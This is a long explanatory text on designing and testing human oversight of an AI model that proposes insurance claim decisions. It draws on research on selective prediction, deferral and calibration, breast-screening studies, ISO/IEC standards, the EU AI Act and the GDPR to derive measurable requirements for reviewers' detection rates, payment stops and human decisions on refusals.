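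*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) defines the two standard measures of selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, which in an office is the automation rate. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, or the error rate if all errors count the same. Lowering the confidence threshold raises both, at least if the confidence scores are any good. If the claims office automates only the low-risk claims, its automation rate is 60% and the error rate on automated claims is 1%. Adding the medium-risk claims raises these to 90% and 3.3%. The 3.3% looks close to break-even because it averages 6,000 claims that don't need review with 3,000 that do. The office should therefore judge each step by the error rate of the claims it adds.

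*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a system that sorted wildlife photographs from the Serengeti into those with animals and those without, and passed about 1% of them to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on. Selecting images this way cut the estimated human time from 302 hours to about 3.

When a model has low confidence in its answer, a person won't necessarily do better. Learning to defer therefore uses past decisions to estimate how likely the model and the person each are to be right on a given case. The Serengeti system did something similar, passing on more empty images than images of animals because people often got the animal images wrong. In the claims office, neither the model nor the handler may be able to tell from the file how long a pipe had been leaking, so the office needs a plumber's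 report. A confidence threshold would send that claim to a handler anyway, while learning to defer might direct her time to a claim she is likely to get right.

The early methods trained the model and the handover rule together. According to Saketos and colleagues, later ones can add a rule to a finished model, which suits an insurer that bought its model from a supplier. Either way, the office needs a good record of handlers' own decisions, preferably from before they saw the model's proposals. Google DeepMind (2023) proposed such a system, CoDoC, which learns when to rely on a medical AI and when to defer to clinicians. On mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers. The test used past records, so it doesn't show how clinicians would work with the system.

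Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible answers instead of a confidence score. A common version works like this:

1. Take claims with known right answers that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, record how poorly the right answer fitted the model's prediction.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below.
4. For each new claim, list every answer that scores below the cut-off.

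If new claims resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This percentage is called coverage, and it is different from the share of claims settled automatically. The office could settle a claim automatically when the list contains only "pay" and send it to a handler when it contains both "pay" and "refuse".

The guarantee applies to all claims together, so the office could meet it with 99% on windscreens and only 64% on water damage. It also doesn't keep the error rate on automated claims below 10%. If half the lists contain both answers, those lists can't be wrong, so all the permitted errors could fall on the other half, the automated claims. Their error rate could then reach 20% without breaking the 90% guarantee.

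Lists may be more useful when there are many possible answers, such as ten causes of a leak. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomised trial that people were more accurate with conformal lists, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions that the theory doesn't determine how a person should best use such a list.

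### Breast screening as a real test

German breast screening gives an idea of what human review adds when an AI has tagged a case as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. In the group screened with AI, the software tagged 154,891 examinations (59.4%) as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They called back 1,905 of these women for further tests and found 20 cancers.

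Having radiologists read the "normal" examinations thus led to about 94 unnecessary recalls for every cancer found. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the AI should have decided these cases alone. But if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, as many people would probably agree, the review was worthwhile, leaving aside the radiologists' time. Applying the break-even rule therefore requires a judgement about how bad each error is.

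Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with the group without AI, detection would have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher and recalls were 2.5% lower. However, no site tried leaving these examinations unread, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some of the researchers worked for its manufacturer. The 20 cancers also exclude any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

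The British GEMINI study shows the effect of moving a threshold. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an extra human review, which found 11 cancers. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the AI flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers. The 449 cases flagged only at the original threshold included one cancer, compared with about one per 90 cases among the 896.

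### What can make the calculation wrong

A model's confidence score may not match its error rate. Scores are calibrated if the model is right on 92% of the claims it scores as 92% certain. If the model scored the medium-risk claims as 99% certain, the office would leave them unreviewed and make 240 errors on them instead of 151. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 language models 200 questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, so even an upgrade that improves accuracy may require a new threshold.

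Badly calibrated scores can still put claims in the right order. As *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, accuracy on the cases a model keeps depends only on that order. An office with a fixed 400 hours for review could therefore review the 4,000 claims with the lowest scores. But to decide whether 400 hours is the right amount, it needs actual error rates. The safest way to get them is to group claims by score and have experts audit a sample from each group.

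If an audit of 500 low-risk claims found five errors, the office could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 2.1%, which is under the 3.2% break-even rate. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a single error, and more if the cases resemble each other, as claims from one storm would. Lonkar also warns that a system may be well calibrated on individual words but not on whole documents, so the office has to audit final decisions.

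Error rates change over time, which is called drift. If garages adopted a new invoice layout and the error rate on low-risk claims rose from 1% to 5%, the model would send out 300 wrong decisions instead of 60. Review would now help, reducing them to 234, but the office wouldn't know this because nobody reviews those claims.

The model and its reviewers may also make the same mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors tended to coincide, and that prompting the models to think differently did not reliably help. The detection rate may therefore be lowest on the hardest claims. If handlers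 caught only 5% of errors on those claims, the break-even rate would be 29%, and reviewing even the high-risk claims would barely reduce errors.

Giving reviewers AI assistance doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

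Reviewers may also behave differently once the system chooses their cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed that common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate number of cases from rare categories. They then had 226 people classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images showed smooth ones, but only 62% when 90% of the images did. They may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one.

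Earlier research on airport security and breast screening found the opposite problem, that people missed whatever was rare. Pesenti and colleagues studied untrained people who got no feedback, so claims handlers may react differently. It would still be sensible to tell handlers what mix of claims to expect, and to measure their detection and false-override rates on the claims they will actually get.

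A "safe" label may also make people less careful. In the German study, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal when at least one of the two radiologists used the software that displayed the tag, and 2.3 when the tag was hidden from both. The numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the software, so this doesn't prove that the label caused the difference. Long hours may also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets reviewers' accuracy vary with the work they have already done and sets upper and lower limits on their workload.

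### When to review below the break-even rate

Some claims should go to a person even if review slightly increases the number of errors. The clearest examples are claims where a mistake could lead to a rare disaster, such as a family staying in an unsafe house. Lonkar recommends setting a maximum rate for each critical type of error and applying it however well the model performs on average. If the office can't show that the model stays below the maximum, it should send every claim with signs of structural damage to a person. Other claims need a human decision because the policyholder has a right to one.

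The office also needs to review some low-risk claims to find out whether they are still low-risk. Each month, an experienced colleague could work out the right answer for 200 of them chosen at random. She would expect to find about two errors if the error rate were 1%, and about ten if it were 5%.

If people must review low-risk claims, the office should try to reduce false overrides. Across all 6,000 claims, handlers would change about 155 proposals, 119 of which were already correct. A colleague could check the changed decisions in about 16 hours before they go out, without asking the handlers to justify them. If she restored nine out of ten of the wrongly changed proposals and left the good changes alone, 36 errors would remain, compared with 143 after ordinary review and 60 with no review. The review and the second check together would still take more than 600 hours to prevent 24 errors,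 so they make sense only for claims that a person has to decide anyway.

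## Writing requirements that can be tested

The calculations for the claims office were based on reviewers catching 60% of the model's errors. An office that plans its staffing around that figure should also require reviewers to catch at least that share, because a lower rate would leave more wrong decisions for the same hours of review.

Many requirements for AI systems are too vague to check. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes a method for turning concerns about AI into specifications. One of its sample entries, for software that screens job applications, is "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which doesn't specify what to build or what to measure. Another entry requires a plain-language explanation with every decision. A tester could check that each decision has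 an explanation, but an explanation that no recruiter understands would pass that test. The example also lists human oversight as a concern but gives no entry for it.

### The parts of a requirement

A testable requirement starts from a need that somebody has expressed, and adds five things:

- **Owner:** the person who must make sure the office meets it, and who has the budget and authority to do so.
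- **Condition of use:** the claims, staff and workload it applies to.
- **Fit criterion:** the measurable result that counts as meeting it.
- **Test:** how the office will find out, and how often.
- **Consequence of failure:** what the office will change if the result is too low.

A manager should usually own any requirement about handlers' work, since handlers can't change their own workload or redesign the screen. The condition of use matters because reviewers who catch 60% of errors on a quiet morning may catch far fewer when a flood has increased their workload. The office should agree on the consequence of failing the test before running it, so that nobody yet has a bad result to explain away.

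### Reliance: keeping a right answer

Suppose handlers tell the office manager that the model's advice sometimes leads them to abandon a decision that later proves right. This complaint could become the following requirement.

| Part | Reliance on water-damage claims |
|---|---|
| Need | Handlers should not give up a right answer because the model disagrees |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Condition of use | Trained handlers with their usual workload and about fourteen and a half minutes a claim |
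| Fit criterion | Handlers keep at least 80% of their right answers when the model's proposal is wrong, and switch at least 50% of the time when their own answer is wrong and the proposal is right |
| Test | Twice a year, handlers decide old claims with known answers, before and after seeing a proposal |
| Consequence of failure | Handlers record their own decision before the screen shows the proposal, until they pass a second test |

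The second half of the fit criterion stops handlers from passing by ignoring the model.

The office can derive the 80% from the detection rate it needs. Suppose that, on claims where the model is wrong, handlers working alone reach the right decision 75% of the time. If they keep 80% of those right answers after seeing the proposal, they correct 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the model's errors. This assumes that handlers who make the same mistake as the model don't change their minds. If handlers working alone were right on only half of these claims, they could correct at most 50% of the errors, even if they kept every right answer. To reach 60%, the office would need better files or better training.

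Eighty per cent is a demanding target. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy by almost half, so they would probably have fallen short of it.

### Control: catching errors and stopping payments

This office needs two requirements for control, because a handler who spots a wrong refusal uses different tools from a team leader who halts a payment run.

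| Part | Catching errors | Stopping payments |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Policyholders need someone to notice when the model is wrong | The insurer needs to halt a faulty run before much money leaves |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of payments |
| Condition of use | Medium- and high-risk claims, with the usual workload and time | Every payment run, including nights and holidays |
| Fit criterion | Handlers catch at least 60% of planted errors and wrongly change at most 2% of right proposals | No payment leaves more than ten minutes after the duty team leader's order, and a list shows which payments have gone |
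| Test | Each quarter, 100 planted errors among a larger number of right proposals | Each quarter, an unannounced drill with a test account |
| Consequence of failure | A second handler reads every proposed refusal until the team passes | Automatic payments stop until a repeat drill succeeds |

The 60% follows from a limit on harm. Suppose the executive who answers for complaints will accept at most 350 wrong decisions a month. Low-risk claims, which the office doesn't review, account for 60 errors, and reviewers add about 69 by changing correct proposals. That leaves room for 221 missed errors out of the 540 in the medium- and high-risk claims, so reviewers have to catch at least 59%.

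The office also has to choose a pass mark for the test. If catching 60 out of 100 errors were enough, a team that catches 55% of errors on average would pass almost one time in five. With a pass mark of 69, a team that catches 60% on average would pass only about 4% of the time, so a pass would be good evidence that the team meets the requirement. Staff would then have to catch about 75% of errors to be fairly sure of passing. The stricter mark is still the better choice for refusals, because with a lower one the policyholder would bear the risk of a team passing by luck.

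The ten-minute limit also comes from a calculation. If the run sends five payments a minute and the payment tool rejects anything above £400, at most 50 payments totalling £20,000 could go out before it stops, and the insurer could deduct most of that from the repairers' next bills. But the ten minutes start only when the team leader gives the order. If nobody notices the fault until morning, even a perfect stop button can't prevent the payments already made, so the office also needs a requirement for detecting faults, such as an alert within five minutes if payments reach twice the usual total.

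### Autonomy: a person decides every refusal

The office has already decided that the model may not refuse claims. The requirement turns that decision into something an auditor can check.

| Part | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Need | Policyholders want a person to decide a refusal and to be able to explain it |
| Owner | The executive who answers for complaints |
| Condition of use | All claims at all times, including after storms and during system failures |
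| Fit criterion | No refusal goes out unless a named handler has already decided to refuse and recorded the grounds she found in the file |
| Test | Before launch and after every update, testers try to send a refusal without a handler; every night, a program matches each refusal to a handler's decision |
| Consequence of failure | The model loses access to outgoing letters that day, and within two working days a handler reconsiders each affected claim and contacts the policyholder |

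The fit criterion allows no exceptions, so the test should cover every letter. A program can do this with almost no effort, whereas a sample audit of 500 refusals could easily miss a single breach.

The word "refusal" needs a definition, or the system could meet the requirement and still deny people money. It could pay £50 on a £5,000 claim, close a file as withdrawn when a document is missing, or keep asking for more evidence. The definition should include partial payments, closures and claims that have waited more than, say, 30 days for a decision. The requirement should also specify that the handler is human, so that another AI system can't approve refusals.

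This test shows that a handler made a decision before the letter went out, but not that she thought about the claim, so the office also needs the reliance and detection requirements.

### The vocabulary of the standards

An office can take its terms from ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The model lists qualities to consider when writing a specification. According to ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024), one use of the list is to check whether a set of requirements is complete.

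The website ISO 25000 summarises the definitions. User controllability is the degree to which a user can adequately intervene in an AI system's operation. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can do so in time to avoid damage or danger. Transparency is the degree to which stakeholders receive adequate information about the system.

User controllability lets a handler rewrite a refusal letter, and intervenability lets a team leader halt the payment run. The standard lists user controllability under "interaction capability" and intervenability under "security", so an insurer that divides the work by heading could give them to different teams. The definition of transparency concerns the information handlers receive, so transparency could be high even if they understand nothing. Nobody can test "adequately" or "in time" until the office replaces them with figures such as the 60%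 or the ten minutes.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 concerns controllability, meaning that a human or another external agent can intervene in an AI system's functioning. It covers whether that agent can observe the system's state, how control passes between the agent and the system, and what resources the transfer takes. A system that only other software can stop could still count as controllable under this definition, so an office that wants a person in control has to specify that the agent be human.

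Two newer documents deal with human oversight directly. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance, so it will mostly contain recommendations. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, aims to cover requirements of the EU's AI Act. The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is closer to a specification than the older vocabulary is. It lists clauses on how quickly people must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, how to handle overload, and how to test for automation bias. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state.

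| Document | Contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | User controllability, intervenability and transparency | Published in 2023 and adopted as a European standard in 2024; voting on a draft second edition had closed by June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability and the transfer of control | Published in 2024 as a technical specification |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft open for comment in Germany until February 2026; in final production in June 2026 |
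| prEN 18229-3 | Requirements for human oversight | Draft published in August 2026 and open for comment in Germany until 7 October |

According to ISO's *Software engineering*, the second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 will replace the first, so a contract that cites the standard should give the edition's year. Older guides to the AI Act may also cite the wrong part of the European standard. As late as February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) said that EN 18229-1 was expected to explain how to design oversight, but that topic now has its own part.

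The European draft may still change. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment round goes well. Comments from that round then go into the next version. If the measure covers this draft, the first published version could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

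According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is also meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An insurer that buys its model can use the draft to question the supplier, but will have to write the requirements for its own handlers.

### Requirements from the AI Act

Suppose the insurer also has policyholders in the EU. Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, and the claims model may not be one. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for windscreens or burst pipes. But if software used the log of overrides to evaluate individual handlers, that software could fall under Annex III's employment heading.

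The office should record its reasoning either way. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most teams have an opinion about whether their system is high-risk but few have an approved decision. It mentions insurance claim routing as a use that needs more thought than a general chatbot.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, giving the late arrival of standards as one reason. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that EU safety law regulates.

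Article 14 is about designing systems so that people can oversee them. It is a useful checklist even for an office whose systems are not classed as high-risk.

| Article 14 | Demand | Possible test in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | All the tests above, taken together |
| (2) | Oversight prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Repeat the planted-error test on a busy day, when handlers may approve without reading |
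| (3) | Measures suit the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | Check that each requirement names who must build and who must operate the control |
| (4)(a) | Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, and can detect anomalies | A team leader notices a simulated fall in accuracy within a week |
| (4)(b) | Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Handlers keep 80% of their right answers |
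| (4)(c) | Overseers interpret the output correctly | A handler correctly explains nine out of ten sample proposals |
| (4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A handler does each of these without a team leader's permission |
| (4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system safely | The payment run stops within ten minutes |
| (5) | Two people confirm a match from certain remote biometric systems | Not relevant to claims |

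Item (4)(b) requires less than the office needs. A handler can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong proposal, yet a certificate from an hour's training might satisfy the wording. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, goes further by recommending a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could cause a real error.

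Under the guideline, which isn't legally binding, the deployer identifies what its process requires and runs acceptance tests, and the provider builds the mechanisms. The insurer should therefore put the stop function and the forced-error mode in the purchase contract, since it may not be able to add them later. AESIA also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. The office needs both entries to calculate how often handlers override the model.

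Article 26 contains the deployer's own duties. These paragraphs bear most directly on an office like this one:

| Article 26 | Duty | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Follow the provider's instructions for use | A manager checks each update's instructions before the office installs it |
| (2) | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Every reviewer has passed the planted-error test and may reverse any proposal |
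| (4) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where the deployer controls it | The office tests new invoice layouts before the model reads them |
| (5) | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if necessary | A named person can suspend the model for any type of claim the same day |
| (6) | Keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | The office can reconstruct any decision from the past year |
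| (7) | Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work | The works council receives the specification a month before launch |
| (11) | Tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them | Every decision letter mentions the model |

Under paragraph 3, the deployer keeps its other legal duties and remains free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The remaining paragraphs cover registration by public authorities, data protection assessments, biometric searches by the police, and cooperation with regulators.

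The July amendments softened a separate duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support that knowledge. The European Commission's *Article 26* still states that people who oversee high-risk systems must have the necessary competence and training, so offering them a course won't be enough.

### Data protection and platform work

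Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already limits solely automated decisions, whatever the AI system's risk category. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For a refused claim, the office could require that a handler who took no part in the refusal answers each challenge, reads any new evidence and has the power to pay.

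A decision may still fall under Article 22 if the person reviewing it approves everything. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automatic score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The insurer could face a similar argument if handlers almost never departed from the model's proposals. Evidence that the handlers catch a good share of planted errors would help the insurer show that they make the decisions themselves.

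The Platform Work Directive sets more specific rules for people, such as couriers and drivers, who work through digital labour platforms. EU countries must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. A worker can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the authority to override them, and the law protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job.

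The directive does not cover the insurer's employed handlers, but the office could adopt similar rules. A two-week limit for answering appeals is easy to test. So is a rule that managers may not count overrides against handlers in appraisals, because a works council could check the appraisal forms.

### From a broad value to a measure

Laws and standards supply requirements one at a time, so an office also needs a way to check whether the whole set covers its risks. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis systems, offers one. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, including "autonomy and control". That dimension has two risk areas: how people and the AI application divide the tasks, and whether people have the information and power they need.

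The assessor first establishes how much protection the application needs. For each risk area, she then analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for judging whether the application meets them, and documents the measures taken. These measures cover data, the AI component, its embedding in the surrounding software, and operation. Finally, she assesses the risk area as a whole.

In the claims office, one risk in dividing the tasks is that the model refuses a valid claim and nobody notices. The objective is that a person decides every refusal, and the criterion is that no refusal goes out without a handler's decision. The measures could be:

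- For data, a set of old refusals with known right answers.
- For the AI component, a tested confidence score that marks doubtful proposals.
- For embedding, a block on letters that lack a handler's decision.
- For operation, the nightly check of every refusal.

If the office had only the confidence score, the four headings would make the gaps easy to see. The catalogue ends with an assessment across dimensions. The office would need this because a detailed log of overrides improves control but exposes handlers to surveillance.

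Poretschkin and colleagues point out that quality criteria depend heavily on the context in which people use the application. An insurer therefore can't find out from a catalogue for every kind of AI whether 60% is enough. The German original of their catalogue also dates from 2021, before the AI Act was final, so the office would have to add the legal duties itself.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort those duties into eleven high-level requirements, break each requirement into smaller parts, and match every part to a way of checking it. They call a check a "control" if it examines processes and documents, and a "test" if it measures how the system behaves. They also record whether each check applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

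The mapping lists seven checks for human oversight. Three concern people's place in the process: a manual override, supervision by operators, and defined responsibilities in the organisation. Three more concern users' choices: informed consent, adjustable preferences, and the option to switch AI functions on or off. The last is a log that reveals tampering. All seven are controls, whereas the checks for technical robustness include tests, such as stress testing, attacks by friendly experts, and checks on whether confidence scores match performance.

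Villamizar and colleagues propose another way to turn duties into specifications. They would combine a method that raises 60 possible concerns about a machine-learning project with templates that separate context, requirements and system design. This could help an office find missing requirements and track where each came from. But putting a concern in the right document doesn't make it testable, as the entry about complying with the AI Act shows.

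### When a ticked box replaces a working control

If every handler in the claims office approved every proposal without reading the file, the office would make 600 wrong decisions a month, as many as with no reviewers. It could probably still pass the four checks on override, supervision, responsibilities and logging, because the screen has an override button, the organisation chart names a supervisor, and the log can't be altered. The result of the supervision check would depend on how the assessor determined whether operators "are able to" intervene.

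IAPP reports that firms often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. AESIA's guideline lists 32 items of documentation, most of them manuals, governance documents and statements of requirements. One item describes the forced-error function, but none specifically records how many forced errors people caught.

Such documents still have a purpose, because a test can show that a team leader stopped the payments in eight minutes last March, but only an assigned responsibility ensures that someone is on duty tonight. Buscemi and colleagues describe controls and tests as complementary and don't present their mapping as exhaustive. A control that depends on what people do also needs a test. The test for the override button would measure how often handlers use it when the model is wrong.

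Passing a test can also become a formality. If the planted errors are always wrong dates, handlers will learn to look for wrong dates, and their scores will rise even though they miss other kinds of error. The owner of the requirement should therefore have no part in choosing the errors.

### Who decides what counts as effective

The harder objection is that nobody has agreed how good oversight must be. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no detection rate or time limit. An insurer whose claims handlers catch 60% of the system's errors can't be certain that a regulator or court would call that effective.

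Setting a single required detection rate in law would probably be a mistake. One of AESIA's examples is an insulin pump, where a doctor who caught only 60% of dangerous doses would not be adequate protection. For small windscreen payments, even a 60% detection rate may not justify the cost of review. Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk, the autonomy and the context, which leaves the deployer room to set and justify its own thresholds.

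The office may set whatever threshold it already meets. Suppose the first test shows that handlers catch 45% of planted errors, and a manager proposes lowering the requirement to 45%. Because the office derived its original requirement from a limit of 350 wrong decisions a month, anyone can calculate that the change would result in about 426. The executive would have to sign off on the extra 76 and explain to the works council, the auditor and perhaps a regulator why policyholders should bear them.

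She should also see separate figures for refusals and payments. Handlers could meet the 60% requirement overall by catching most wrong payments but hardly any wrong refusals, even though the requirement is meant to protect people who are wrongly refused.

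## Giving people the means, time and authority to intervene

Handlers may fail to catch 60% of the model's errors even if they pay close attention. They might be unable to change a proposal on the screen, have three minutes for a file that needs fourteen, or have a manager who questions every reversal. The office should remove these obstacles before it tests the handlers' skill.

### Six means of control

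Each way of intervening depends on something the office has to provide.

| Means | What it needs to work | Example in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The evidence, and enough time to read it | A handler decides every refusal |
| Veto within a delay | Notice of the action, and someone on duty before the delay ends | Staff can cancel small windscreen payments, which wait overnight |
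| Correction | Facts and outputs that a person can edit, and a system that uses the changes | A handler adds a plumber's report and asks for a new proposal |
| Undo | A way to discover the error while it is still reversible | The insurer deducts a wrong payment from a repairer's next bill |
| Stop to a safe state | A state in which waiting does little harm | A team leader halts the payment run |
| Limits on scope | Someone who sets the limits and keeps them up to date | The payment tool rejects anything above £400 |

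The safe state needs the most thought, because stopping a system can also do harm. If a team leader halts every payment, a family with a burst pipe may have to wait for the money to repair it. A safe stop would hold the windscreen payments and pass urgent claims to handlers.

### Approving decisions and watching over them

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "human in the loop" more narrowly than common usage, which covers any arrangement that involves a person. In their definition, a person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without her, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can step in to change or prevent them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

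On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, this change is the step from level 5, where a person must approve the system's decision, to level 6, where a person can veto it. The step reverses the effect of doing nothing: if the handler is ill or busy, a refusal waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

Approval protects people better when one wrong decision does serious harm and there are few enough decisions to read each one properly. Supervision works better when cases are numerous, errors are rare, or a fault shows up only as a pattern. For example, a claims handler approving her fortieth windscreen payment of the morning adds little protection, but a team leader who sees the whole day's payments might notice that one garage has billed for the same windscreen twice.

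Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor can protect people better than an approver who clicks "yes" to everything. They don't compare the two in practice, but earlier studies of radiologists and bank staff show the approver's weakness clearly enough.

Supervision also varies in timing. Baum and Laux's criterion is whether someone can act before a decision takes effect, however long that takes. The overnight hold meets it, but a monthly review of refusals doesn't. If a system acts too fast for anyone to step in, as a car's emergency braking does, people can still adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

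One person may hold both roles, but a handler who decides refusals is part of the process, so it is harder for her to notice a mistake that she and the model share. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent supervisor elsewhere in the organisation, or showing the handler where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They also ask whether she could have reached the same judgement without the system. If she reads only the model's summary of a file, she probably couldn't, so she needs the original documents.

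### When control is real

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for an effective supervisor:

- She has the power to change what the system does or what follows from it.
- She knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response.
- She has enough self-control to stay attentive and carry out her decision.
- She intends to reduce the risk.

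They argue that someone with the power, the knowledge and the self-control is morally responsible for the result. Intention is also needed, because a person could be fully responsible and still not care.

An office can undermine any of these conditions without meaning to. A broken stop button gives a team leader only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, as would an override that the next overnight update reverses. Reviewing nearly identical files for eight hours would wear down most people's attention. A team leader whose bonus depends on low payouts has a reason to let wrong refusals stand.

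Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. An office can use the conditions to find what is missing, but not to prove that its arrangements are good enough.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much choice people need. In its experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to decide what to do in each. Six possible actions appeared each time, but an AI left only six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

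People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with more. The study found no clear difference between having two, four or six options. Accuracy improved only for people with one option, which is unsurprising, because the AI always left the right action available until the last emergency. The participants were also novices with nothing at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt rather than how responsible they were.

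Faas and colleagues warn that a designer might be tempted to add a useless second option so that people feel responsible. An insurance system can block payments above the policy limit without doing harm, but a claims handler needs to be able to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence, and each choice has to take effect.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for what a weapon did. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned these conditions into four properties designers can work on.

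Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and not to irrelevant factors. A claims model that refused more claims whenever the insurer was over budget would fail this condition, because it should respond to what the policy covers. Tracing means that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. Since one person is enough, a knowledgeable designer could satisfy this condition even if the claims handlers had no idea what they were signing.

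The four properties ask for more than that:

| Property | Example in the claims office |
|---|---|
| The system stays within a defined set of situations, chosen on moral as well as technical grounds | The model could assess a house with structural damage, but the office sends every such claim to a person |
| People and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits | "Sudden damage" means the same in the policy, in the training data and to the handler |
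| People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility | A handler who answers for a refusal has the file, the time and the power to pay |
| Clear links connect the system's actions to people who know that they are responsible | The log connects each automatic payment to the handover threshold and the team leader who set it |

Part of the third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. This is a useful check on any job description. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the AI's recommendations, and so may lose the ability to use her authority.

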